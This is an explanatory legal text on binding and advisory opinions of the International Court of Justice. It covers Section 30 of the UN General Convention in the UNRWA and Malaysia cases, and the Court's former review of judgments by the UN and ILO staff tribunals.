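The judges listed Section 30 among the relevant provisions of the Convention near the start of their part on privileges and immunities, but discussed it only at the end. Two participants had argued that Israel could limit UNRWA's immunities because of its security concerns and its doubts about the agency's neutrality. The judges accepted that the UN must prevent and address abuses, and that its staff cannot use their immunities to protect activities outside their functions. But a member state with such a complaint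 has to raise it within the existing legal framework.

The opinion, as circulated by the United Nations (2025), describes that framework in stages. Under Section 21 of the Convention, the UN must cooperate with national authorities to prevent abuse, and the Secretary-General must waive an official's immunity if the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN. The UN also investigates allegations against its own staff, and the member state must cooperate. If a difference "remains" after that, Section 30 requires a request to the Court. The judges quoted the clause, including the promise to accept the opinion as decisive, and concluded that no member may revoke the UN's immunities on its own.

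The Court then found, by ten votes to one, that Israel must fully respect the inviolability of UN premises, including UNRWA's, and the immunities of UN officials and experts. Neither finding refers to Section 30. Vice-President Sebutinde, who voted against both, thought the immunities cover only conduct in the proper execution of the UN's functions, and that nobody had thoroughly investigated the complaints against UNRWA. The Court's summary describes six of the judges' eight separate opinions and declarations, including Sebutinde's, and mentions no discussion of Section 30 in any of them.

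The Malaysian case influenced the Court's 2025 opinion. In 1999 the Court had held that national courts must presume that the Secretary-General is right about an expert's immunity. In 2025 it applied the same presumption to officials and buildings. If the UN determines that a facility is still UN premises, states must accept this unless they have the most compelling reasons not to.

### Is any part of it decisive?

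The argument for treating part of the opinion as decisive starts from the text of Section 30. The clause requires a difference between the UN and a member, and a request under Article 96 on a legal question involved in it. The requesting body does not have to cite Section 30. By December 2024 the UN and Israel openly disagreed about UNRWA's immunities, and the Assembly made its request under Article 96. The Court answered, and Section 30 provides that the parties shall accept "the opinion given by the Court" as decisive.

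Romania's case does not directly contradict this argument. The judges in that case inferred that the Council had not meant to use the clause, partly because Romania had a reservation that would have blocked it. Israel has no such reservation, and the General Assembly deliberately repeated the Secretary-General's remark about a difference. It is hard to see why it would have done so unless it had Section 30 in mind.

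But the 1989 opinion also provides the best argument on the other side. The Economic and Social Council had expressly concluded that a difference with Romania had arisen, and the judges still held that the request was not made under Section 30, because the Council had neither referred to the clause nor intended to invoke it. In 2024 the Assembly only noted in a preamble that a difference might exist, and made no finding of its own. If the Council's express conclusion was not enough to bring its request under Section 30, the Assembly's weaker statement should not be either.

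In 2025, the judges described Section 30 as the next step if a difference remains, which also suggests that they did not think their own opinion was already that step. In 1999, by contrast, they stated that Malaysia must accept their opinion as decisive.

It is also fairer for a state to know that its opponent has invoked Section 30, because it can then prepare for a binding result. Malaysia acknowledged in the proceedings that it faced one. If a body could leave unclear whether it was invoking Section 30, and the UN could later claim that the opinion was decisive, governments would have to treat every request that touched on the Convention like a lawsuit and would have more reason to make reservations.

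The opinion is probably not decisive. Even if it were, only the two findings on premises and on officials and experts would be decisive, because Section 30 covers the Convention but not humanitarian law, human rights or the Charter. The judges were also careful to identify Israel's obligations without determining whether Israel had violated them, so Israel could accept both findings as decisive and still deny that a particular raid or closure was a breach.

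### The letter of January 2026 and its sequel

On 8 January 2026 Guterres wrote to Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, warning that he could take the matter to the Court if Israel did not repeal its laws against UNRWA and return the agency's property. The warning implied that he thought the 2025 opinion had not ended the dispute. To go to the Court, he would first have to persuade an authorised UN organ to request an advisory opinion.

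The dispute had not eased by the autumn. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for support for relief agency for Palestine refugees* (2026) reports a speech Guterres gave to ministers on 24 September. He said UNRWA had lost schools, health centres and a training centre in East Jerusalem, and that its headquarters there had been bulldozed. He called these actions inconsistent with Israel's obligations under the Charter and the General Convention, and asked governments for political and financial support. The article does not mention a request under Section 30, but a UN organ may still have made one.

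The questions in a new request could be much more precise than those the Assembly asked in 2024. For example, the Court could be asked whether the destruction of the headquarters breached the inviolability of UN premises, and whether Israel must pay for the damage. The Court has already interpreted the relevant provisions, so it would mainly have to apply them to the facts. Israel, which joined the convention without a reservation, would then find it very hard to deny that it had to accept the answer.

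### What triggers the clause?

A difference under Section 30 can arise without a formal disagreement about the wording of the Convention. In Malaysia's case, it began when the government did not pass on the Secretary-General's finding. The court said that such a failure could itself lead to proceedings under Section 30. It had already held in the 1988 case about the PLO's mission that a government can create a dispute by its conduct even if it offers no legal argument, so a state cannot avoid the clause by staying silent.

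Section 30 does not require negotiations or set a deadline for them. In practice the UN has tried to settle first, and the 2025 opinion makes this look more like a duty. The judges held that Israel's obligation to cooperate requires it to consult and negotiate when a difference arises with the UN. They also placed Section 30 after the other ways of dealing with an alleged abuse. A government could now object that a request has come too early. The UN would have a good answer if it could show a record like its record with Malaysia, which included written warnings, two visits by an envoy and a draft settlement.

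The most important step is a UN organ's decision to use the clause. Although Section 30 says a request "shall be made", nobody can force the Economic and Social Council or the General Assembly to make one, and both can ask for ordinary advice instead. That choice has large legal consequences, but it depends on members' support. The Council agreed on the Malaysian request without a vote. In Romania's case, fewer than half of the members who took part supported even an ordinary request, and they outnumbered the opponents only because so many others abstained.

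The Malaysian request is the best model for a body that wants a decisive answer. The Council stated that a difference had arisen within the meaning of Section 30, identified the facts, asked what the state had to do, and repeated that the opinion would be decisive. It also called on Malaysia to suspend the lawsuits until the Court had answered, which was useful because Section 30 does not provide for interim protection.

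### Do states comply?

Only Malaysia has clearly had a duty to accept an opinion under Section 30, and it was slow to do so. Israel received an opinion that was probably only advisory and, according to Guterres, has continued to violate the Convention. But the two disputes differ in much more than the status of the opinion. Malaysia had to protect one of its own citizens from private lawsuits, and doing so did little harm to its interests. Israel regards UNRWA as a threat to its security. Israel might well have rejected a decisive opinion too, and Malaysia might have followed a purely advisory one.

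The promise in Section 30 made some difference in Malaysia before the Court gave its opinion. Everyone involved knew that the opinion would settle the question of immunity, so the claimants had little reason to press on with hearings that might prove useless. Malaysia's lawyers also argued about what the Court should decide, not whether their government would have to accept the decision. Romania, by contrast, had denied from the start that the Court could consider the matter.

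The Malaysian case also shows a practical limit on any decisive opinion about immunity, which is that the Court cannot dismiss the lawsuits itself. The government had promised to accept the answer, but private companies had brought the lawsuits and independent judges were hearing them. The Court could tell the government to pass the opinion on to those judges, and could hold Malaysia responsible if they ignored it.

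## How did the Court review judgments of the UN's staff tribunal?

The UN once had a more direct arrangement than Section 30 for its own employment disputes. Under a procedure that the General Assembly created in 1955 and abolished in 1995, the Court could review a judgment of the UN Administrative Tribunal by advisory opinion, and the UN had to bring the result into line with that opinion. This duty came from the Tribunal's statute, which was an Assembly resolution rather than a treaty. The Court gave three opinions under this procedure and upheld the Tribunal each time.

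### Could the General Assembly refuse to pay?

The UN has immunity in national courts, so its employees cannot normally sue it there. In 1949 the Assembly therefore set up the Administrative Tribunal to decide disputes over their contracts, and made the tribunal's judgments "final and without appeal".

In 1953 the Tribunal ruled in favour of eleven employees. Most were Americans who had lost their jobs after refusing to answer a US Senate subcommittee's questions about communist activities. The Secretary-General asked the Assembly for $179,420 to pay them. Some governments objected, and in December the Assembly asked the Court whether the Assembly had the right "on any grounds" to refuse to pay.

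The League of Nations had faced a similar situation in 1946, when its Assembly, at its final session, refused to pay compensation that the League's tribunal had awarded to thirteen former employees. The Assembly thought the tribunal had exceeded its jurisdiction by examining the Assembly's decisions. No court had the power to review the awards, so the Assembly's decision was final.

In *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to three that the UN General Assembly could not refuse to give effect to the Tribunal's compensation awards. The Tribunal gave reasoned judgments, settled disputes about its own competence and could order the Secretary-General to reverse a decision. The Assembly could dismiss a Tribunal member only if all the other members thought him unsuited to the job. The Court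 concluded from these features that the Tribunal was a court rather than an advisory committee, so its final judgments bound the parties. In a staff case, the parties are the employee and the UN, which the Secretary-General represents. Because the Assembly is an organ of the UN, the judgment binds it too.

Several governments had argued that the Assembly could not give a tribunal the power to bind the Assembly itself. The Charter does not mention a staff tribunal, but the judges thought it implied the power to create one. They reasoned that without a tribunal, the UN's immunity would leave its staff with no judicial remedy, which would fit badly with the Charter's aim of promoting justice for individuals. They also rejected an objection based on the Assembly's control of the budget. The Assembly approves the UN's spending, but some of that spending, including the awards, meets obligations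 the UN already has. Nor did the judges accept that a subordinate body cannot bind its creator, since national legislatures commonly create courts whose decisions bind them.

The judges also said that the Assembly could amend the Tribunal's statute so that another body reviewed future judgments. But they said the Assembly could not review past judgments and was badly suited to reviewing any, because a political body could hardly weigh evidence and declare the law, especially when the UN was one of the parties.

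This was an ordinary, non-binding opinion, but the Assembly accepted it and arranged to pay the awards. In December 1954 it also accepted "in principle" that the Tribunal's judgments should be subject to judicial review.

### The argument over who could start a review

Governments pressed for a way to review the staff tribunal's judgments; neither the staff nor the Secretary-General had asked for one. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Special Committee on Review of Administrative Tribunal Judgments* (1955), the staff's representatives were not convinced that review was necessary, and the Secretary-General had felt no need for it in normal cases. He wanted at most a "safety valve", whose success might be measured by how rarely it was used. Forty years later, Argentina's delegate recalled in the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 10th Meeting* (1995) that some states had disliked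 decisions in favour of UN staff and that the cold war had influenced them.

The committee that drafted the procedure had eighteen members, though the Soviet Union sent no representative. Its members broadly agreed that a review should be exceptional and not reopen the facts, but they disagreed about which body should carry it out. A 1954 draft resolution circulated by the United Nations had proposed a separate Board of Judicial Review, and six governments on the committee still wanted a new tribunal. Syria's representative argued that the Court existed for disputes between states, and that using advisory opinions to review staff cases would go against the spirit of Article 34 of its Statute. He and El Salvador's representative also found it anomalous to review binding judgments through a procedure that produced only advice.

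Ten governments preferred the Court because it had the highest standing, it already existed, and the ILO's tribunal had used a similar procedure since 1946. Four of the ten responded to the concern that the Court could only give advice by suggesting that the UN could agree in advance to accept its opinions.

The committee also disagreed about whether a member state should be able to start a review. Eight governments thought that only the Secretary-General and the employee should have that right, because a state would not have been a party to the original case. Belgium and India feared that employees would look to their own governments for protection, even though the Charter requires them to be independent of governments. Norway thought a state would have no interest to represent, since the employee acted for himself and the Secretary-General acted for the whole organisation.

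The United States answered that only the UN's members could represent some of its interests, and that a review which ignored those interests would fail in its purpose. Israel's representative used the Court's reasoning from 1954 to argue that if the party to a staff case was the UN and not the Secretary-General, another organ could represent the UN at the review stage without adding a new party. Brazil's representative said more bluntly that the whole question had political origins, and that a review states could not start would be superfluous because nobody else had wanted one.

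The UN General Assembly gave member states the right to apply for review of the tribunal's judgments. It adopted the new procedure on 8 November 1955 by 33 votes to 17, with 9 abstentions, according to the voting record of its *Procedure for review of United Nations Administrative Tribunal judgments* (1955).

### How Article 11 worked

The procedure became Article 11 of the Tribunal's statute. It had five steps:

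1. A member state, the Secretary-General or the employee objected to a judgment and applied to a screening committee, the Committee on Applications for Review of Administrative Tribunal Judgements.
2. The applicant had to rely on at least one of four grounds. These were that the Tribunal had exceeded its jurisdiction, that it had failed to exercise jurisdiction it possessed, that it had made an error of law "relating to the provisions of the Charter", or that it had committed a fundamental procedural error which caused a failure of justice.
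3. The committee decided whether the application had "a substantial basis". If so, it had to request an advisory opinion from the Court.
4. The Secretary-General sent the Court the employee's views.
5. After the opinion, the Secretary-General either gave effect to it or asked the Tribunal to meet specially. The Tribunal then confirmed its judgment or gave a new one, "in conformity with the opinion of the Court".

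The screening committee consisted of the states that had served on the General Committee, the Assembly's steering group, at the Assembly's latest regular session. The Assembly authorised the screening committee to request opinions under Article 96 of the Charter.

The fifth step served the same purpose as the promise in Section 30 to accept an opinion as decisive. Employees had signed no treaty, but their contracts incorporated the staff regulations, which let them take cases to the Tribunal under the conditions in its statute. They therefore accepted the possibility of review when they took the job. A member state that applied for a review took on no duty to accept the opinion as decisive. It was not a party to the employment dispute, so it could challenge a judgment and lose nothing if the Court disagreed.

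### The three cases

| | Fasla (1973) | Mortished (1982) | Yakimetz (1987) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's complaint | The UN did not renew his contract | The UN refused him a grant on retirement | The UN did not keep him on when his contract ended |
| Who applied for review | The employee | The United States | The employee |
| The Tribunal's alleged errors | Failure to exercise jurisdiction; fundamental procedural error | Error of Charter law; excess of jurisdiction | Failure to exercise jurisdiction; error of Charter law |
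| Vote to answer the request | 10–3 | 9–6 | Unanimous |
| Votes to uphold the Tribunal | 9–4 and 10–3 | 10–5 and 12–3 | Unanimous and 11–3 |

### Fasla and the limits of review

Mohamed Fasla worked for the UN Development Programme on a fixed-term contract that ended in December 1969. When the Programme did not renew it, he went to an internal appeals board and then to the Tribunal. He was dissatisfied with the Tribunal's judgment of April 1972, partly because he thought it had not fully considered his claims for damage to his reputation and career, or ordered the correction of his personnel record. The screening committee asked the Court whether the Tribunal had, as he contended, failed to exercise its jurisdiction or committed a fundamental procedural error.

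This was the first request in the nearly eighteen years since the Assembly had adopted Article 11, so the Court began by examining the procedure itself. The screening committee was a political body doing work that a legal body would normally do. The judges saw "no necessary incompatibility" between that and a fair judicial process, though they acknowledged some difficulty with the procedure. They also rejected the objection that the employee was at an inherent disadvantage. As in 1956, they held that the effect the statute gave the opinion was no reason to refuse the request. One dissenting judge believed the Court had no competence to answer and doubted that the "so-called review" was really judicial (International Court of Justice, 1973).

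According to the summary of the International Court of Justice's *Application for Review of Judgement No. 158* (1973), the judges then explained that an applicant could not use a permitted ground of challenge to attack the substance of the Tribunal's decision. The Tribunal failed to exercise jurisdiction if it left a relevant power unused, deliberately or by oversight. The Court could therefore intervene if the Tribunal had forgotten to rule on a claim for unpaid salary, for example, but not if it had considered the claim and awarded too little.

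The judges read the procedural ground just as strictly. An error counted only if it violated an employee's fundamental right to present their case, orally or in writing, and to have the Tribunal consider it before deciding. Most of Fasla's complaints were about how the Tribunal had judged his claims, not about its procedure. His one procedural complaint was that it had not given adequate reasons, and the Court found its reasons sufficient. He also argued that the UN had recalled him and let his contract lapse for improper motives, but he had never asked the Tribunal to cancel those decisions on that basis, so its not doing so could hardly count as a failure.

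Fasla also asked for his legal costs. The Court made no order, but said it might be undesirable for employees to pay for a review that the screening committee had found to have a substantial basis.

### Mortished and the problem of a state as applicant

Mortished, an Irish official, retired from the UN's Geneva office in 1980. The UN paid many departing employees a repatriation grant to help them resettle, and some collected it without moving. In December 1979 the Assembly resolved that from January employees would receive the grant only if they provided evidence that they had moved away from the country where they last worked. Mortished provided none, so the UN refused to pay him. The Tribunal ruled that he had earned the grant under the earlier rules and awarded him compensation equal to the grant.

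The United States applied for a review, not Mortished or the Secretary-General, according to the United Nations. The case raised much the same issue as the awards of 1953, since a tribunal that the Assembly created was limiting the effect of the Assembly's own decision. The screening committee asked the Court whether the Tribunal's judgment was "warranted" in finding that the resolution could not have immediate effect.

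"Warranted" was not one of the four grounds, and read literally, the question would have had the Court decide the whole case again. The judges read it more narrowly, as whether the Tribunal had made an error of Charter law or exceeded its jurisdiction, and answered no to both (International Court of Justice, 1982). The Tribunal had tried to reconcile the resolution with another Assembly rule that protected employees' acquired rights. The judges did not have to decide whether they would have struck the same balance, because an error in interpreting the staff rules was outside their review unless it was also an error about the Charter.

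In Fasla's case the Court had warned that a request which began with a member state would need closer examination. The objections raised in 1955 now applied to Mortished, who had won against his employer and then had to defend the result because a government that had not been a party applied for review. That government also helped decide whether its application should go to the Court. By established practice, the five permanent members of the Security Council hold vice-presidencies of the General Assembly every year, which gave them seats on the General Committee and therefore on the screening committee.

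The Court criticised irregularities in how the committee had handled the application, but thought it more important to help the UN give its staff system a secure legal basis. It agreed to answer by nine votes to six, the closest vote in the three cases.

The states' right to apply can reasonably be defended. The United Nations' *Review of the Procedure Provided for Under Article 11 of the Statute* (1994), a report by the Secretary-General, explained that Article 11 was meant mainly to let governments challenge a judgment before judges instead of in the Assembly, where political considerations might decide the matter, as the League's example suggested. Giving employees another level of appeal was never its main purpose, according to the report. On that view, the American application was the only one of the three that used the procedure for its main purpose, and it worked. The United States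 put its objection to the Court and lost, and the award stood. But the burden of protecting the Tribunal from politics fell on an employee who had already won.

### Yakimetz and the meaning of a Charter error

Vladimir Yakimetz was a Soviet official whose government had seconded him to the UN on a fixed-term contract. In 1983 he applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from Soviet government service. The UN let his contract expire that December. Yakimetz argued that his good record entitled him to proper consideration for a permanent post, and that the Secretary-General had wrongly treated his secondment as an obstacle. The Tribunal ruled against him in June 1984.

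The screening committee asked the Court whether the Tribunal had failed to exercise its jurisdiction by not answering whether any legal impediment prevented the UN from employing Yakimetz further. It also asked whether the Tribunal had "err[ed] on questions of law relating to provisions of the Charter", in the words of an order by the International Court of Justice (1984).

On the first question, all the judges agreed that the Tribunal had considered the point, though its judgment did not address it clearly. The second question was harder because almost any dispute about UN employment can be connected to the Charter. Article 100 protects staff from pressure by governments, and Article 101 makes competence and integrity the main considerations in hiring. If every bad staffing decision were an error of Charter law, the Court would become a general court of appeal for UN employees. The majority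 avoided this by leaving it to the Tribunal to decide whether the Secretary-General had given Yakimetz reasonable consideration.

Schwebel, Jennings and Evensen thought that the Tribunal had made an error of Charter law, and they wrote dissenting opinions in the International Court of Justice's *Application for Review of Judgment No. 333* (1987). Much depended on how the judges read this ground, since they could see the same facts as an ordinary personnel matter or as a breach of a basic rule about the UN's staff.

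The opinion also came late. The Court received the request in September 1984 and answered it in May 1987, more than three years after Yakimetz had lost his job.

### Why the Assembly abolished the review

By October 1994 the screening committee had received 92 applications and sent three of them to the Court. In 1955 the Secretary-General had said that rare use would be a sign of success, meaning that few people would apply. Instead, many disappointed employees applied, and almost all failed at the first stage.

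In 1993 Australia, Benin, France and Ireland asked the Assembly to reconsider the procedure. The United Nations' *Review of the Procedure Provided for Under Article 11 of the Statute* (1994) contains the replies from governments, which were almost entirely hostile to the procedure. France complained that votes in the screening committee were based more on geographical solidarity than on legal logic. Ireland, which had served two terms on the committee, noted that members were not required to have any legal expertise. It thought most or all of the committee's decisions had been correct, but could see why a rejected applicant might doubt that. Several governments thought the Court should not spend time on personnel disputes. The United Kingdom wrote that the procedure had never helped any employee or member state.

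The Court never disagreed with the Tribunal, but this is weaker evidence against the procedure than it seems. France, although it wanted the procedure abolished, pointed out that three cases are too few to judge by and that the possibility of review might have made the Tribunal more careful. The Court also read the grounds for review narrowly, which made disagreement unlikely. Because the Court upheld every judgment, nobody had to replace one that it had found defective, so the binding part of Article 11 was never really tested. Governments' main complaints were about the body that chose the cases, the kind of case that reached the Court, and the delay and expense, not the binding effect.

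The Secretary-General's 1994 report recommended abolishing the review procedure but also set out an argument for keeping part of it. Under that argument, member states could still apply for review when they believed the Tribunal had exceeded its jurisdiction or misread the Charter. Those questions concern the division of power between the Assembly and its Tribunal, not the merits of an employee's case. Belgium and Sri Lanka opposed keeping any part of the procedure.

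The United Kingdom thought the review procedure unnecessary, because the Assembly could request an ordinary opinion or change the staff rules. It could do both, but neither would fully replace the procedure. Under the Court's 1954 reasoning, the Assembly has to pay a final award whatever it later learns about the law, so an ordinary opinion would help only with future cases. Governments were evidently willing to accept that loss. The report noted that in forty years the Tribunal had shown little sign of exceeding its powers.

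In its resolution *Review of the Procedure Provided for Under Article 11 of the Statute* (1995), the UN General Assembly deleted Article 11 for judgments given after the end of that year, giving as its reason that the procedure had not proved "a constructive or useful element" in deciding staff disputes. Earlier judgments remained open to review under the old rules.

### The two tribunals since 2009

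The abolition of the Court's review left UN employees with a single court and no appeal. They could only ask the Tribunal to revise its own judgment when an important new fact came to light. Many governments had preferred this arrangement and hoped that an ombudsman, an independent official who mediates complaints, would settle more disputes before they reached a court. The UN appointed one in 2002. Argentina, however, had suggested in 1994 that the UN replace the internal appeals board, which could only make recommendations, with a proper court of first instance and turn the Administrative Tribunal into a court of appeal.

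The UN adopted a system very similar to this on 1 July 2009. Employees now bring cases to the UN Dispute Tribunal, whose professional judges sit in New York, Geneva and Nairobi and give binding judgments. Either side can appeal to the UN Appeals Tribunal, whose decisions are final. The old Administrative Tribunal closed at the end of that year.

As under Article 11, an appellant can argue that the first tribunal exceeded its jurisdiction, failed to exercise it or made a procedural error that affected the decision. The Appeals Tribunal can also correct any error of law, whether or not it concerns the Charter, and any error of fact that led to a manifestly unreasonable decision. Under these rules, Fasla could have asked it to reconsider how the judges had assessed his claims, which the ICJ had refused to do.

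Employees no longer need permission from a committee of diplomats to appeal. Member states cannot appeal, so a government in the position of the United States in 1981 would have to persuade the Secretary-General to appeal on the UN's behalf, as India and Norway had suggested in 1955.

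## Why did the ILO give up the Court's review of its tribunal?

The ILO also let the International Court of Justice review judgments of its staff tribunal until 2016, twenty-one years after the UN had dropped its own arrangement. Under Article XII of the tribunal's statute, an employer could challenge a judgment but an employee could not, and the Court's opinion was binding. The Court gave two such opinions, in 1956 and 2012, and upheld the tribunal both times. In the 2012 opinion, it questioned whether such an unequal procedure was still acceptable, and the ILO abolished the procedure four years later.

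### How Article XII worked

The ILO has immunity in national courts, so its employees take disputes about their contracts to its Administrative Tribunal. The League of Nations set up the tribunal in 1927, and the ILO took it over in 1946. Its judgments were "final and without appeal", but Article XII made an exception for the employer. The ILO's Governing Body could send a judgment to the Court if it thought the tribunal had wrongly confirmed its own jurisdiction, or that there had been "a fundamental fault in the procedure followed". Under the article's second paragraph, the Court's opinion "shall be binding".

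The ground concerning jurisdiction also favoured the employer because it covered only decisions in which the tribunal had accepted a case. If the tribunal wrongly turned a case away, the employee had no other court to go to, and nobody could ask the Court to correct the mistake. The employer's own board decided whether to go to the Court and wrote the questions, with no screening committee like the UN's.

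Article XII did not specify what would happen after a successful challenge. Under the UN's procedure, its tribunal could meet again and give a new judgment that followed the Court's opinion. Article XII only made the opinion on the judgment's validity binding, so it was unclear whether the ILO tribunal would hear the employee's case again.

In 1949 the ILO opened its tribunal to other intergovernmental organisations. An organisation joins by sending the ILO a declaration recognising the tribunal's jurisdiction, and the Governing Body must approve the declaration. An annex to the statute gave each organisation's executive board the same right of challenge as the Governing Body. The World Health Organization joined in 1949, UNESCO in 1953, the IAEA in 1959 and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 1997. By 2015 the tribunal served 59 organisations with nearly 56,000 employees,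 according to an ILO paper on its workload (2015).

Most of these organisations could not have used Article XII, because a body also needs authority under Article 96 of the UN Charter to request an opinion. The International Court of Justice emphasised this in *Judgment No. 2867 of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization* (2012). The ILO could not authorise its own organs or any other institution to challenge the tribunal's decisions in this way by adopting the statute. The largest member, the European Patent Organisation, had about 8,800 employees, but the General Assembly had not authorised it to request opinions. Neither the organisation nor its employees could go to the Court, so they were on equal terms.

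### UNESCO's challenge

In the early 1950s the US government investigated the loyalty of Americans who worked for international organisations. Four Americans at UNESCO (Duberg, Leff, Wilcox and Bernstein) refused to cooperate with the board running the inquiry. UNESCO's Director-General decided that, by refusing, they had not shown the integrity he expected, and did not renew their fixed-term contracts. The tribunal ruled in favour of all four in 1955, and UNESCO's Executive Board took the judgments to the Court.

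The Board asked whether the tribunal had been competent to hear the complaints. If so, it asked whether the tribunal could rule on whether the Director-General had used his power over renewals in UNESCO's interest, and on how he ought to respond to a member state's policies. Finally, it asked whether the judgments were valid.

UNESCO mainly argued that a fixed-term contract ends on its expiry date and gives no right to another. The tribunal could hear only complaints that an employer had broken the terms of an appointment or the staff rules, and UNESCO believed it had broken neither. The judges replied that a complaint needed a genuine connection with those terms or rules but did not have to be right. The four employees could show such a connection because the Director-General had announced in 1954 that he would offer new contracts to employees who met the required standards and whose services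 UNESCO needed.

The Court found by ten votes to three that the tribunal had jurisdiction, and by the same majority that its judgments could no longer be challenged. It declined, by nine votes to four, to answer the question about the Director-General's powers, because that question concerned how the tribunal had used its jurisdiction. The judges explained that a tribunal does not lose its jurisdiction by misinterpreting the law, a passage the International Court of Justice quoted again in 2012. Without that limit, Article XII would have given employers, but not employees, a general right of appeal.

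### How the Court dealt with inequality in 1956

The Court's Statute added a second inequality. UNESCO could submit documents and speak at a hearing, but individuals cannot appear before the Court, even when the case is about their own jobs. The judges had UNESCO forward the employees' views in writing and held no hearing, so UNESCO could not speak when the employees couldn't.

The judges could not do anything similar about the right to start a review. They accepted that both sides can normally challenge a judgment and that Article XII departed from this. But they reasoned that the inequality arose before the Court examined the case and did not affect how it did so. They also called the inequality "somewhat nominal", because the four employees had won at the tribunal and had nothing to complain about.

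That argument is weak because an employer will normally challenge only a judgment it has lost. The employee in an Article XII case will therefore nearly always have won at the tribunal, which makes the inequality look nominal. The inequality actually harmed employees who had lost because of a serious procedural error, since their cases could not reach the Court.

The judges also feared that refusing to answer "would imperil the working of the régime" that gave employees judicial protection. They had a practical reason to worry, because organisations had accepted the tribunal on the understanding that they could challenge its rulings.

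Four judges voted against answering the request. Hackworth, Badawi, Read and Córdova wrote dissenting opinions, and Córdova rejected the Court's competence altogether.

### Who employed Ana Teresa Saez García?

More than fifty years passed before an organisation used Article XII again. The International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency in Rome, finances rural projects in poorer countries. It housed the Global Mechanism, a small body that a UN convention on desertification had created to help affected countries raise money. Ana Teresa Saez García worked at the Global Mechanism on fixed-term contracts.

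In December 2005 the Global Mechanism's managing director decided not to renew her contract beyond March 2006, saying that her post would be eliminated. In 2007 IFAD's internal appeals board unanimously recommended reinstating her and paying her lost salary. IFAD's president rejected the recommendation, so she went to the ILO tribunal. In February 2010 the tribunal set aside the president's decision and awarded her damages and costs.

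That April, IFAD's Executive Board asked the Court for an opinion. IFAD argued that she had never been on its staff and that she worked for the Global Mechanism, which had not accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction.

The Board asked the Court nine questions. The first was whether the tribunal had been competent to hear her complaint, but in it the Board also described her as a member of the Global Mechanism's staff, for which IFAD "acts merely as housing organization". That description assumed the answer to the main point in dispute. In each of the next seven, the Board asked whether a step in the tribunal's decision or reasoning was outside the tribunal's jurisdiction "and/or" a fundamental procedural fault. The last was whether the judgment was valid.

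The Court remarked that requesting bodies should word their questions neutrally. It found unanimously that the tribunal had jurisdiction and that the judgment was valid. The Global Mechanism had no power to make contracts, and the letters appointing Saez García established an employment relationship with IFAD. IFAD had also let her use its internal appeals board without objecting that she was not its employee. The other seven questions needed no separate answers. They repeated the issue of jurisdiction or attacked the tribunal's reasoning, which the Court had no power to review, and IFAD had not shown a fundamental fault in the procedure.

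The Court gave its opinion in February 2012, almost two years after the request and more than six years after the decision that ended Saez García's employment. IFAD had asked the tribunal to suspend the judgment while the opinion was pending, but the tribunal refused in July 2011 because it had no power to do so. *Application for the Suspension of the Execution of Judgment No 2867* (2021), a law report of that ruling, lists among its subjects a tribunal's inability to assess the soundness of its own judgments.

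### An opponent who delivers the letters

The Court again held no hearing. It told IFAD to forward the employee's statements and gave both sides the same deadlines. IFAD asked for a hearing several times, and Saez García opposed it.

The arrangement worked badly. When her lawyer wrote to the Court directly, the Registrar replied that all her communications had to go through IFAD. IFAD at first failed to pass some of them on, and the Court had to instruct it to forward them without controlling their content. IFAD also did not tell her promptly about its procedural requests. IFAD took fifteen months, and three requests from the Court, to supply the complete documents. The judges concluded that both sides eventually had an adequate and largely equal opportunity to argue their case, but recorded their concern about the delay.

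IFAD justified its conduct by arguing that the proceedings did not really involve Saez García, because the International Court of Justice was interpreting an agreement between IFAD and the ILO to which she was not a party. The Court rejected this because she had sued IFAD and won, and IFAD was trying to overturn that result, so the real dispute was between the two of them. The Court also found that IFAD's argument would have defeated its own request, because the General Assembly had not authorised IFAD to ask about its relations with other specialised agencies.

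IFAD also compared Article XII to investment arbitration, in which only a foreign investor can start a case against the host state. The judges thought this was the wrong comparison, because starting an arbitration resembles the employee's original complaint to the tribunal, while Article XII concerned what happens after a decision. Once an arbitration award has been made, the Convention on the Settlement of Investment Disputes, which governs some of these arbitrations, lets both sides seek to annul it.

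### Why the Court changed its tone

In 1956 the Court had treated unequal access as a tolerable drawback. By 2012 the law on fair trials had developed, which the judges illustrated with two comments by the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. The 1984 comment did little more than repeat the treaty's rule that everyone is equal before the courts. In its much more detailed comment of 2007, the Committee explained that the treaty does not guarantee an appeal in non-criminal cases, but that if the law gives one side a procedural right, the other side must have it too, unless there are objective and reasonable grounds for the difference.

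The judges found no such grounds for Article XII. They wrote that "questions may now properly be asked" about whether the 1946 system satisfied the modern principle of equal access. They also no longer accepted that employees' protection depended on the review. They thought it mattered most that employees could take their employer to an independent tribunal at all.

These criticisms might have justified refusing to answer, as Saez García had argued. But the Court did not find the reasons for refusing compelling enough, particularly after the steps it had taken to make the proceedings fairer. The opinion helped her more than a refusal might have, because it ended the dispute over whether her judgment was valid.

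Judge Greenwood attached a declaration that discussed the "disparity" between the two sides. Fife explained in May 2026 that the International Law Commission's drafting committee had taken the word from this declaration for guideline 8 of the Commission's draft guidelines on disputes involving international organisations. Under that guideline, organisations and private parties should settle disputes with due regard for any disparity between them. The committee preferred the word to "imbalance" and meant the guideline to also cover cases in which the private party is stronger.

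### The repeal

The ILO's secretariat proposed repealing Article XII in its 2015 paper, which was mainly about a backlog of cases. It called the article a "juridical anachronism" that did not give the two sides equal means to argue their case. It pointed out that organisations had used the article only twice in nearly seventy years, and that the UN had abolished its own review in 1995. It also quoted the tribunal, which had described the procedure in a 2011 ruling as "fundamentally imbalanced to the detriment of staff members".

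The ILO consulted the sixty organisations that then used the tribunal. The Governing Body approved the repeal in March 2016, and the International Labour Conference, the ILO's annual meeting of governments, employers and workers, adopted it on 7 June. United Nations (2022) summarises the reasons as equality of access to justice and equality of arms, the principle that both sides should have the same means of arguing their case.

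The ILO achieved equality between employers and employees by ending employers' right to seek the Court's review. It could instead have given employees the same right, but that might have brought the Court many cases. The tribunal delivered 167 judgments in its two sessions of 2015 alone, and the UN's experience suggested that many disappointed employees would apply. Employees would still have had to send their arguments through their employers, because only an amendment to the Court's Statute could have let them appear before the Court.

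In place of Article XII, the ILO's *Statute of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization* now allows applications to the tribunal for the interpretation, execution or review of a judgment. The tribunal had already accepted applications for review on limited grounds, so the amendment confirmed an existing practice. Both sides can use this remedy, but the tribunal itself decides whether it made a mistake.

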